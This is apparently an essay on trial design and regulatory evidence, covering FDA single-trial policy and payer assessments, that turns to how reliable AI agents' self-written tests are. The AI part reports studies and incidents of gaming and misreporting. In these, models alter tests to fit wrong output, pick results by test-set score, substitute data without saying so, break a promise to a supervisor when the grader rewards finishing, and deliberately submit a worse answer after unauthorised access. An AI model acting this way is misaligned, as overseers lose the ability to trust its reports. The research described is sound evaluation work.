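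In the first study of Amgen's lung cancer drug sotorasib, daily doses from 180 to 960 mg produced similar amounts of drug in the blood, and Amgen chose the highest. The FDA granted accelerated approval at that dose in May 2021 but required Amgen to compare it with 240 mg. In that trial of 209 patients, tumours shrank in 33% of those on 960 mg and 25% of those on 240 mg. The cancer took about as long to progress on either dose (5.4 and 5.6 months). Severe side effects were more common on 960 mg, but the FDA let Amgen keep that dose.

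The trial was too small to show whether the higher dose worked better. The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from about 4 points in favour of the lower dose to 20 in favour of the higher. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points, Amgen would have needed about 670 patients per arm. Dose comparisons of the usual size can reveal a large difference in side effects, but they will often miss a moderate difference in benefit. They are still worth running before approval, when a company can change the dose without persuading doctors that the old one was wrong.

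### While the trial runs

A company that could see its results as they came in might stop the trial when they happened to look good. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, made up of doctors and statisticians who see the results for each arm while the company does not. The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. But the company usually appoints and pays the members, and it decides whether to follow their advice. American rules require such a committee only for some emergency research.

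Orexigen's trial of the obesity drug Contrave, with about 8,900 patients, shows the danger of interim results. The trial counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. When a quarter of the planned number of events had occurred, 35 patients on the drug and 59 on placebo had had one. Orexigen disclosed these figures in a 2015 patent filing, although they were supposed to remain confidential. At the halfway point, the totals were 90 and 102. Between the two counts, 55 patients on the drug and 43 on placebo had an event, so the drug's early advantage was probably luck.

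A committee can also see a warning and fail to act on it strongly enough. In late 1999, VIGOR's committee learned that 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. It let the trial continue and asked Merck for a plan to analyse these events. In its plan, Merck set the early cut-off that kept three heart attacks out of the published article. The committee had a reason to continue the trial, because nobody yet knew whether naproxen was protecting patients' hearts or how large rofecoxib's stomach benefit was.

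Inspectors check whether clinics followed the protocol and whether the patients exist, but they visit few clinics. A government review found that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. In *Advancing Innovation in Early-Stage Clinical Trials*, testimony to Congress, Hwang (2026) suggested requiring the FDA to inspect a minimum share of the foreign sites in any trial submitted for approval.

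More inspections would catch more fraud, but an inspector who finds that a clinic gave every patient the prescribed dose of an outdated comparator has nothing to report. Hwang also suggested that the FDA formally review control arms and attest whether they reflect American standards of care. That would cost far less than inspections, because a reviewer can judge a comparator from the protocol.

### Reanalysis and outside advisers

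When the trial ends, the company sends the FDA its own report and the data on each patient. Agency statisticians can repeat the planned analysis, try other assumptions about missing patient data and look for signs of bias. A company therefore cannot hide a failed endpoint from the agency by writing a flattering article. The antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues studied looked far more successful in journals than in the FDA's files.

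Reviewers cannot recover information that the trial never collected. If the schizophrenia trial used too low a dose of the older drug, no analysis will show how patients would have done on the right dose.

FDA reviewers found two problems when they reanalyzed Amgen's confirmatory trial of the cancer drug sotorasib. The trial compared sotorasib with docetaxel, a standard chemotherapy, in 345 patients, who knew which treatment they were getting. Their cancer took a median of 5.6 months to progress on sotorasib and 4.5 on docetaxel, but the sotorasib patients did not live longer. Of the patients assigned to docetaxel, 13% had dropped out before receiving any, compared with 1% in the sotorasib arm. There were also signs that doctors had judged progression differently in the two arms.

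The FDA consulted a committee of outside experts in October 2023, and they voted ten to two that the result on progression could not be reliably interpreted. The FDA then refused to convert the approval and required another confirmatory trial, but it let Amgen keep selling the drug.

Advisers can also object to the choice of patients. Hwang describes two cancer drugs that FDA committees voted against partly for this reason. The committee that reviewed sintilimab in 2022 objected that its pivotal trial had enrolled only patients in China, and the FDA refused the drug. The committee that reviewed the myeloma drug belantamab mafodotin in 2025 objected that its pivotal trials had enrolled too few Americans, but the FDA approved it three months later for a narrower group of patients. The votes do not bind the agency, which had earlier approved aducanumab despite a committee's vote against it.

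### Why the FDA used to expect two trials

The 1962 law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the FDA generally took the plural to mean at least two. Each trial normally needs a one-sided p-value below 0.025, so a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial but only a 0.0625% chance (0.025 × 0.025), or about 6 in 10,000, of passing two independent trials.

How much the second trial adds depends on how many of the tested drugs work. The table assumes 1,000 drugs and an 80% chance that a working drug passes each trial.

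| Drugs that work | Trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Share of passing drugs that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | One | 240 | 18 | 93% |
| 300 | Two | 192 | Fewer than 1 | 99.8% |
| 50 | One | 40 | 24 | 63% |
| 50 | Two | 32 | Fewer than 1 | 98% |

One trial may be enough when the science behind a drug is strong, but when it is weak, more than a third of the drugs that pass a single trial do not work. However strong the science is, a second trial also rejects a fifth of the working drugs that passed the first.

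One large trial could do better than two smaller ones. If a company put all the patients into a single trial and the FDA lowered the threshold to 0.0625%, a useless drug would pass as rarely as before, but a working drug would pass 77% of the time instead of 64%. The company would lose a check on mistakes peculiar to one trial, such as an unusual group of patients or a badly run clinic. But two trials with the same design share any fault in that design, so the painkiller that beats a placebo but not the older pill would pass both.

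The number of trials required also affects which drugs companies test. Suppose each trial costs $30 million and a company knows that its drug is useless. Running two trials would be profitable on average only if approval brought in more than $96 billion ($60 million divided by 0.000625), compared with $1.2 billion for one trial at the usual threshold.

### One trial as the default

Since 1997, Congress has let the FDA accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and by the 2020s the agency often did. According to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, new approvals from 2017 onward were most often based on one study. In December 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that one trial would become the norm (Eglovitch 2025, *This Week at FDA*).

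The detailed argument followed in February in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), which declared one trial with confirmatory evidence to be the agency's default. Vinay Prasad, the critic of PARADIGM-HF's run-in, by then headed the FDA centre that regulates vaccines and other biological products. He and Makary argued that the two-trial rule dates from a time when companies tested substances they barely understood, and that reviewers can now also consider how a drug works in the body, its effect on biological markers and the results of related drugs. By their estimate, dropping a trial would save a company $30 million to $150 million and bring drugs to patients sooner.

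Their best argument is that even four trials can lead to a wrong conclusion if the control arm is substandard or the endpoint dubious. They acknowledged that critics had faulted the FDA for letting companies compare new drugs with treatments Americans no longer use, and said that reviewers with only one trial could examine it more closely. This is right, but closer scrutiny of the comparator does not require dropping the second trial, and the FDA could have insisted on better comparators under the old rule.

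Biological reasoning is also less dependable than the article suggests. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, whose effect on leukaemia is large enough to show up in national death rates. Doctors had a plausible mechanism for encainide and flecainide too, but those drugs killed patients. The article does say that the agency may still demand more trials for drugs with vague mechanisms or surrogate outcomes.

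Reactions from outside the agency were mixed. In interviews for *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the former commissioner Robert Califf called the approach reasonable and said that more than half of approvals already relied on one trial with supporting evidence. He worried mainly that a short article could not contain the necessary details. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked whether anyone had consulted the agency's own drug reviewers or other countries' regulators. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer centre for years, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the change and how the agency announced it had contributed to his departure.

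Investors wanted to know when the FDA would still require two trials, and BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* raised the same question. The answer matters most for common diseases because, as AJMC noted, many drugs for cancer and rare diseases had already won approval with one trial.

### What counts as highly persuasive

In June 2026 the FDA published a draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, which is more demanding than the February article. It describes two ways to get approval with a single trial.

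A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, usually good trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs in the same disease. For the schizophrenia drug, this evidence might be successful trials of older drugs with the same mechanism. Those trials would support the claim that the new drug works, but not a claim that it works better.

Without such evidence, the trial itself must be "highly persuasive", and results from early-phase studies may then be enough to confirm it. The FDA expects such a trial to have

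- a broad group of patients at several sites, including enough Americans
- a control arm that reflects current standard of care
- an endpoint that matters to patients, such as death or irreversible harm
- a large and statistically convincing effect, with support from secondary endpoints and across subgroups
- few missing data, and results that survive reasonable changes in the assumptions

If companies had to meet this list, they would lose much of their freedom to choose comparators, patients and endpoints. A trial with an outdated control arm would not meet it, and one that relied on tumour shrinkage probably wouldn't either. The agency also addresses the false-positive problem in the table above. Its draft states that the usual threshold of 0.025 may be too lenient if a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial, but does not specify a stricter one. The agency also warns that a well-run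 trial showing no effect can undermine a successful one, as happened with aducanumab.

The weakness of the draft guidance is that companies need not follow it. The FDA also promises flexibility for rare and serious diseases, and in October it announced a separate plan for more flexible reviews of rare-disease drugs (Jensen, 2026, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). Every item in the list of features leaves room for judgement, which helps companies that negotiate well. In *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding advised its clients to treat the draft as a guide to building a persuasive case, not as a shortcut.

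### The position in December 2026

Makary resigned in May, before the draft appeared. In July the FDA backed away from some of the policies he had announced in journals. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, DeGette (2026) told a congressional hearing that she had asked the agency about such announcements, and it had replied that they were not guidance and did not state FDA policy. BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary's informal policy pronouncements* (2026) noted that the agency gave this answer in an unpublished letter, which left companies unsure what the policy was.

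RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* identifies two of the disowned articles, and neither is the one on single trials. One concerned CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's own modified immune cells to attack cancer. In it, FDA officials had asked for stricter comparisons, saying that a new therapy should generally prove better than its control and that a company planning a non-inferiority trial must justify it.

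The June draft strengthens the one-trial policy but is not final either. The FDA accepted comments on it until 22 September, and it is still marked "not for implementation". The agency's 1998 guidance stays in place until a final version replaces it. For now, a company planning a trial relies on the 1997 law, which permits one trial, and on what FDA staff tell it at the end-of-phase-2 meeting.

The people who will finish the draft are also changing. The White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner, Heidi Overton, in November. Kyle Diamantas, who had run the agency since Makary left, resigned effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). His successor, Sara Brenner, will also be acting commissioner and can normally serve 210 days without Senate confirmation (McCrear, 2026, *Sara Brenner Takes Over as Acting FDA Commissioner as Overton Exits*).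 A new deputy commissioner for drugs, Jeff Vacirca, is due early in 2027. These changes don't alter the law, but they make a stable policy on single trials less likely in the near future.

### Payers who name the comparator

Approval lets a company sell its drug, but in many countries an insurer or health service still has to pay for it. Since 2011, Germany has assessed at this stage whether a new drug offers any benefit over existing treatment, a question that regulators leave out. A national committee of insurers, doctors and hospitals names the comparator, the treatment with which it will compare the drug. The company then submits its evidence, and the institute that also judges surrogates assesses the added benefit. If there is none, the drug's price can generally be no higher than the comparator's.

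The committee chooses the comparison that determines the drug's price, and the company has no say in it. The company still controls the trial, but the trial is usually over by the time the committee names the comparison treatment, so the drug may never have been tested against it. Companies can ask for the committee's advice before phase 3 to avoid this.

Of 216 drugs that entered the German market between 2011 and 2017, the institute found a considerable or major benefit for 54 (25%) and no proof of added benefit for 125 (58%), often because the company had no suitable data. Some of those 125 may still be better than the older drugs. Regulators had approved all 216, so approval often leaves doctors not knowing whether a new drug is better than the existing ones.

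For the diabetes drug linagliptin, the German committee wanted a comparison with sulfonylureas, a class of cheap older pills. The makers instead submitted a comparison with sitagliptin, a newer drug that works in the same way as linagliptin. The committee found no proof of added benefit, and the makers did not launch the drug in Germany. Years later, they sponsored a trial of about 6,000 patients that made the comparison with a sulfonylurea that the committee had wanted. This was the more informative comparison, and it partly favoured linagliptin. Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths were about equally common, at 11.8% on linagliptin and 12.0% on the sulfonylurea, but 38% of patients on the sulfonylurea had episodes of low blood sugar, compared with 11% on linagliptin.

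The European Union began joint assessments in January 2025, starting with cancer drugs and advanced therapies such as gene therapies. It will add drugs for rare diseases in 2028 and all other new drugs in 2030. Member states first list the patients, comparators and outcomes that matter to them, and the company must supply evidence on each combination. Because treatment differs between countries, a drug may have to be compared with more alternatives than a single trial can include. Companies then rely on indirect comparisons across separate trials, and these comparisons lack the protection of randomisation. The joint reports describe the evidence, but each country still decides whether to pay for the drug and how much.

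### Trials that no company would run

Even a payer cannot make a company test its drug against every cheap alternative, so governments have sometimes paid for such trials. The largest was ALLHAT, which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began in 1994. Investigators randomly assigned more than 42,000 people with high blood pressure to chlorthalidone, an old, inexpensive diuretic, or to one of three newer drugs.

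The investigators stopped one of the newer drugs, doxazosin, in 2000 because patients taking it developed heart failure about twice as often as those on the diuretic. The other two, amlodipine and lisinopril, did no better than the diuretic at preventing heart attacks and deaths from heart disease, which occurred in 11 to 12% of patients in all three groups over six years. Heart failure was more common on amlodipine (10.2%) than on the diuretic (7.7%). All four drugs lower blood pressure, so trials that measured only blood pressure could not have revealed these differences.

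ALLHAT cost more than $100 million, and the use of diuretics rose only modestly afterwards. Critics also faulted its design because patients who needed a second drug could not take the one that doctors would normally add to lisinopril, and blood pressure in the lisinopril arm stayed slightly higher as a result. Public investigators also make debatable design choices, but those who ran ALLHAT had no product whose sales depended on those choices.

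Like ALLHAT for blood pressure, CATIE compared newer drugs with an older one, in this case for schizophrenia. The US National Institute of Mental Health paid more than $40 million for it, and the results appeared in 2005. The investigators assigned 1,493 patients to one of four newer drugs or to perphenazine, which dates from the 1950s. They measured how long patients stayed on their drug, an outcome that combines benefit and side effects. Within 18 months, 64% of those on olanzapine had stopped, compared with 74 to 82% on the other newer drugs and 75% on perphenazine. Olanzapine also caused the most weight gain.

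Companies had spent a decade comparing the newer antipsychotics with one another, often in trials that favoured the sponsor's drug. A publicly funded trial then showed that most of them had no clear advantage over a cheap older drug on the trial's main measure, though critics disputed the doses. The trial came nine years after olanzapine went on sale, when most doctors already routinely prescribed the newer drugs. Public trials are good at correcting the record, but they come too late to protect the first patients who take a new drug.

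### Who pays the regulator

Critics of this system object that drug companies also help fund the FDA. Since 1992 companies have paid a fee with each application, now more than $4 million, and industry fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. A company owes the fee even if the FDA rejects its drug, so it cannot buy a particular approval. But every five years the agency negotiates with industry over what the fees will fund, mainly faster reviews and more meetings. Congress must renew the arrangement in 2027. The FDA may therefore be slow to demand trials that drug companies dislike.

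How much the fees affect decisions is uncertain. RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* reports that researchers find outside influence on approvals hard to measure. Faster reviews also benefit patients when a drug works, and before 1992 the main complaint was that FDA reviews took too long.

Funding the agency entirely from taxes would leave it more exposed to politicians. DeGette, a Democrat, told the July hearing that the government had cut 3,500 FDA jobs in 2025. She also criticised a programme under which Makary selected companies for faster reviews without published criteria. Payers also have their own interests. German insurers sit on the committee that names the comparator, and they save money whenever a new drug fails to show an added benefit.

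## How AI systems' own tests perform as evidence

Researchers who suspect that a sponsor has designed a flattering trial seldom have an independent trial of the same drug to compare it with. For computer code, an independent test is usually available, because AI developers measure their systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with official tests that the AI does not see. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, put the computing cost of one such test at about a tenth of a cent, so researchers can run both the AI's own test and the official one on each of thousands of answers and count how often the two disagree.

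Most of these experiments involve agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. The agents wrote tests mainly for their own use, not to persuade a questioner. The results therefore show how much a self-written test is worth as evidence, but they show only indirectly what test an AI would propose if people were going to use that test to judge its answer.

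### How much a pass should change one's mind

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on 89 tasks done by typing commands into a computer. AI judges read the record of each attempt, found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and noted what the agent's own checks of that solution had shown. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh system and ran the official test.

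The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. The table gives the average results, excluding the few checks that produced no usable outcome.

| First solution | Agent's checks found an error | Agent's checks found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 61% | 39% |
| Correct | 10% | 90% |

The strength of a pass as evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability that a correct solution passes divided by the probability that a wrong one does:

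0.90 / 0.39 ≈ 2.3.

A pass multiplies the odds that the solution is correct by this number. Only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct, which implies that about 31% of all the first solutions were correct. A pass raised the odds from roughly 4:9 to about 1:1.

If a drug trial has 80% power and a useless drug passes it 2.5% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 32 (80 / 2.5). The next table compares this trial with AI systems' own tests.

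| Chance of being right before the test | After a pass on the agent's own checks | After a pass on the drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 78% |
| 30% | 50% | 93% |
| 50% | 70% | 97% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% |

It would take about four independent tests as good as the agents' to match the evidence from one such trial. Repeating the same test adds no evidence, because a software test normally gives the same result each time.

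The ratio is almost exactly the same as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, where the sponsor chose a lenient test that passed every working drug and three-sevenths of the useless ones. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that a test nobody designed to persuade can be as uninformative as one a persuader would choose.

The quality of the checks varied: the best agent detected 72% of its wrong solutions and the worst 49%, which corresponds to likelihood ratios of about 3.2 and 1.8. A failed check was much better evidence than a pass, since 93% of the solutions in which agents reported an error were wrong. Agents also repaired about half of the errors they found, and their average accuracy rose by 25 percentage points between the first solution and the last. Testing its own work helps an agent improve an answer, even though a pass is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

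### What remains after the repairs

A questioner normally sees an AI system's finished answer rather than its first draft, and a pass on the system's own tests may be even weaker evidence by then. Cuadron and Gupta built 280 chains of 20 requests from parts of the histories of 140 open-source software projects. Ten agents received the requests one at a time, changed the code, ran whatever tests they chose and submitted the result. Hidden tests by the projects' developers then determined whether the agent had fulfilled each request, but the agents never learned the outcome.

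The agents ran tests before 97% of about 55,000 submissions. The hidden tests rejected 8.6% of all submissions and 8.3% of those that followed a passing run of the agent's own tests. The odds that a submission was correct were therefore 10.6 to 1 overall and 11.0 to 1 after a pass, a likelihood ratio of only 1.04.

Timing probably explains much of the difference from 2.3. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, of which 30 are wrong, and its tests detect 18 of the 30. If it repairs all 18, it submits 88 correct programs and 12 wrong ones, and all 100 pass. The tests have raised the share of correct programs from 70% to 88%, but a pass no longer distinguishes a correct program from a wrong one. Using a test to improve an answer therefore removes much of the test's value as evidence.

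The hidden tests also had faults. An AI judge re-examined doubtful cases and attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to the hidden test, usually because the test required more than the request did. If these faults were spread evenly over the submissions, correcting for them would hardly change the ratio.

Cuadron and Gupta conclude that agents test what they wrote rather than what the request asked for. In one chain of requests, GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for earlier behaviour it had to preserve. It found that the latest change had introduced the feature in question, decided there was nothing to preserve, and redesigned the feature. That change was its own work on an earlier request, in a conversation it could no longer see, and two tests for that request then failed.

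Unnoticed mistakes also carry over into later requests. Agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the chains of requests, and a request failed about twice as often when it built on an unnoticed mistake.

### Shared error

A model's wrong answer can pass the model's own test for two reasons. One is shared error, in which the misunderstanding that caused the wrong answer also shapes the test. The other is interest, since training has rewarded the model for getting its answers accepted and a lenient test makes acceptance more likely. Shared error could account for everything described so far.

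*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines how AI models test their own code for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. Six models attempted 17 programming tasks, five times each in two set-ups, and could run and revise their code. They submitted 926 programs, of which 249 were wrong. AI judges classified the weaknesses in the models' own tests of these 249 programs, using categories that the researchers developed partly by reading failed attempts themselves. One program could fall into several categories.

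| Weakness | Share of wrong programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few situations tested | 73% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested only a perfect cube, and its program failed on a distorted shape |
| Only general properties tested | 70% | GLM-5.2 checked features such as symmetry, which a wrong program can also have |
| Test and program shared an error or unchecked assumption | 29% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results |
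| Test or its interpretation altered to fit the program | 12% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| Program changed after the last test | 6% | GPT-5.6 Luna's untested change produced an impossible negative value |
| Test too tolerant | 4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring |

Kimi K3's misreading is the clearest case of shared error. Its program passed all of the model's own tests but failed four of the five official checks. A questioner who reran the model's tests would not have found the error, because the program would have passed again.

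Hamdi and colleagues examined only wrong programs, so their figures do not show how many correct programs had equally weak tests. The categories also overlap. Thin coverage can itself be a shared error, because a programmer who never thinks of distorted shapes will neither write code for them nor test for them.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, partly separated the two. They had models solve 200 problems from a programming contest site and then write test cases, each consisting of an input and the output a correct program should give. The model supplied both in one version and only the inputs in the other, where a correct solution produced the outputs. Pass rates on the model's own cases exceeded those on the official cases by up to 40% in the first version and up to 5% in the second.

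When a correct solution supplies the expected outputs, only the choice of inputs can inflate the program's score, but when the model supplies them, a wrong program can also pass by matching a wrong expected output. Most of the inflation, at least where it was largest, therefore came from mistakes shared by the program and the expected outputs rather than from easy inputs. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026. An agent that can run code and consult references has less need to guess the expected output, which may be why Hamdi and colleagues found thin test coverage more often than shared mistakes.

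Giving the test to a different AI does not necessarily remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that different models' wrong programs tended to fail the same official test cases, while people's mistakes varied much more. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, ten models each reviewed 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong, without being told who had written them. Their judgments were correct 53% of the time. The seven lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and the three strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

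Hamdi and colleagues had more success with a separate tester that wrote its tests from the task description and could run the program but not read its code. With GPT-6 Astra as programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 6 of 85 submissions were wrong. With the roles reversed, 10 were wrong. In single attempts without running any code, GPT-6 Astra had been wrong 18% of the time (about 15 of 85) and Claude Fable 5.1 had been wrong 13% of the time (about 11 of 85). The researchers did not let either model test its own work for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from running code and from extra computing time.

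Writing good tests also seems to be a separate skill from writing good programs. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of 15 models at writing the programs, but only half of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 83% of GPT-6 Astra's tests.

### Tests with no answer to defend

If AI systems write lenient tests because they have an interest in passing them, an AI with no answer of its own might write stricter ones. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write verifiers for 222 tasks instead of solving them. A verifier is a program that should pass every valid solution and fail every invalid one. The tasks included calling software tools, changing records in simulated banks and shops, and repairing code. The researchers ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones, ordinary mistakes and deliberate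 attempts to deceive a verifier.

All 19 models' verifiers erred towards rejection, accepting 21–70% of valid solutions and rejecting 79–96% of invalid ones, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers, the best overall, accepted 67% and rejected 95%. A pass from one of them therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 12, five times that of the agents' checks on their own first solutions.

The two experiments cannot establish that AI systems write strict tests for other people's answers and lenient ones for their own, because the experiments used different tasks, largely different models and different kinds of invalid solutions. Yin and colleagues built their invalid solutions to include known types of mistake, whereas the agents in the study by Luo and colleagues were looking for errors they had just made and overlooked.

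In the records of nine models, 88–96% of wrongful rejections came from verifiers that failed every solution to their task, valid or not, so most of these rejections came from broken verifiers rather than strict ones. An agent testing its own program would probably notice and fix such a fault, because the test would fail a program the agent believed to be correct. Already having a solution can therefore make an agent's test more lenient towards that solution, even if the agent isn't trying to defend it.

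None of these studies made the following controlled comparison. The same model would write tests for the same tasks under three conditions: after solving the task itself, after seeing another model's solution, and with no solution. The researchers would then run all the tests on one common set of solutions, including the model's own wrong ones.

Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra, chosen because the cause of the fault was visible. In eight cases, the agent missed the fault because it had tried the verifier only on solutions that its mistaken rule allowed, a habit the researchers call confirmatory self-testing. One verifier, for a repair to the web framework Django, wrongly rejected changes to a certain kind of file. The agent had tested it with a valid repair to a different file, which passed, and more tests of that kind would not have exposed the mistaken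 rule.

In the other eight cases, the agent never got its verifier to accept a complete solution. For one banking task, the agent's list of permitted actions left out a harmless look-up that the rules allowed, so the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions.

Confirmatory self-testing is another case of shared error, this time between a verifier and the tests of that verifier. The error made the verifier too strict, whereas Kimi K3's misreading made its tests too lenient. A shared mistake can make a test either too strict or too lenient, while an interest in being accepted should mainly make it too lenient.

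### Arbitrary choices and flattering ones

AI systems that carry out whole research projects offer the closest parallel to a sponsor's design decisions, because they choose both what to measure and how to measure it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for biases familiar from human research. The researchers invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that neither system could have encountered it before.

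First, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test its method. The datasets ranged from very easy to very hard, but their names didn't indicate difficulty and their order changed at random. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, an arbitrary pattern but not a self-serving one. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across the difficulty levels until the researchers also showed it the best existing score on each dataset. It then made 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth, up from 18%. That looks self-serving, though the system may only have treated high scores as a sign of a good dataset.

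The researchers also offered two equally valid ways of scoring the results, and corrupted the test data so that one score looked worse. When the instructions listed one of the scores first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including ten in which it was the less favorable. A system choosing the more favorable score would have reported the other one in those ten. When the instructions listed the other score first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the more favorable one in three. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both scores and sometimes replaced them with measures of its own.

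The selection of results was more concerning, because test scores influenced it. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both try several versions of an experiment and use an automatic scoring step to decide which to pursue or report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah took sets of five versions and reversed the order of their scores on the test data, which researchers should consult only once, at the end. The version that was weakest on all the other data then had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that version in 49% of 200 trials, and never when the scores were in their original order. Agent Laboratory chose it in 10% of trials with the reversed scores and 1% with the original ones.

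The effect is similar to a sponsor running several trials and publishing the best one. This can happen without either system having a motive of its own, because their builders let the scoring step see the test results. But a person who asked a question and received the chosen result would be misled just as much.

The AI Scientist v2 also reported accuracies of 97% or more in four of 20 runs, although the researchers had mislabelled enough data to limit an honest result to about 70% or 80%. In some runs it had replaced the data with a smaller or invented set, which the finished papers did not always mention, but it had not looked at the answers.

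Such choices are hard to detect from a finished paper. An AI auditor that saw only the papers recognised problems of these four kinds with 51% accuracy, no better than guessing, but reached 74% when it also had the logs and code. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that of 24 research systems, 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

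### Models that learn to please the grader

Reinforcement learning could give an AI system an interest in the results of its own tests. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

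Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards behaviour A and developers who prefer the opposite, and the other set reversed the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = (rate of A when the grader rewards A) − (rate of A when the grader rewards the opposite).

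A model that follows its developers has a negative gap, and one that follows the grader has a positive gap.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but then could finish the job only by using it.

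| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did when it believed that the grader wanted the job finished, so that belief did not make it less honest. Believing that the grader wanted honesty, however, made it keep its word.

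In tests of coding style, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its response to other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. To check the method, the researchers measured a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These experiments show that training can give a model something like a sponsor's motive, but not that the motive affects test design, because no task required a model to write a test for its own answer. The versions of o3 were also unfinished, and OpenAI did not release any of them in that form.

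Whether a strongly reward-seeking model writes lenient tests would depend on how its answers are graded. If the grader uses hidden tests, the model does best by finding its own mistakes, so it should test itself severely. If the grader accepts any answer that passes the model's own test, the model does best by writing a test that its answer is sure to pass. Developers who train models on tasks without an independent test therefore run a greater risk of creating a model that behaves like a drug trial sponsor.

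A model can also write a lenient test without thinking about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, that a model can learn a narrow habit of cheating, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, simply because it led to reward. A measure based on beliefs about the grader could miss such a habit.

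One incident comes closer to strategic design. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic described a case in which its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. Mythos then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It adjusted its submission to what an evaluator would believe, much as the sponsor does in the persuasion model. This shows that such behaviour is possible, but one case is too few to estimate how common it is.

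Some of the evidence on self-written tests is open to two explanations. When Kimi K3 changed a correct expected value to match its wrong output, the cause may have been a bias toward passing the test or an honest mistake about which value was wrong. People debugging programs are also often unsure whether the code or the test is at fault.

The distinction between shared error and an interest in passing matters more as models improve. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes that its tests share. But if it has an interest in passing, it will also be better at finding tests that its wrong answers pass. Researchers could measure this interest with the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would lead one copy of a model to believe that the grader rewards any answer that passes its own test, and another copy to believe that the grader rewards tests that expose errors. If the first copy's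 tests passed more of its wrong answers, shared error alone could not explain the difference.

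## Which lessons carry over to AI answers

A company that makes batteries for delivery vans asks an AI how to make them last longer. The company's cells already contain a standard additive that slows ageing. The AI recommends a new additive and designs a test in which the company charges and discharges ten cells with the new additive and ten with no additive 200 times at 25 °C, then measures how much capacity they lose. When the company runs the test, the cells with the new additive lose 2 percentage points of capacity and the others lose 4.

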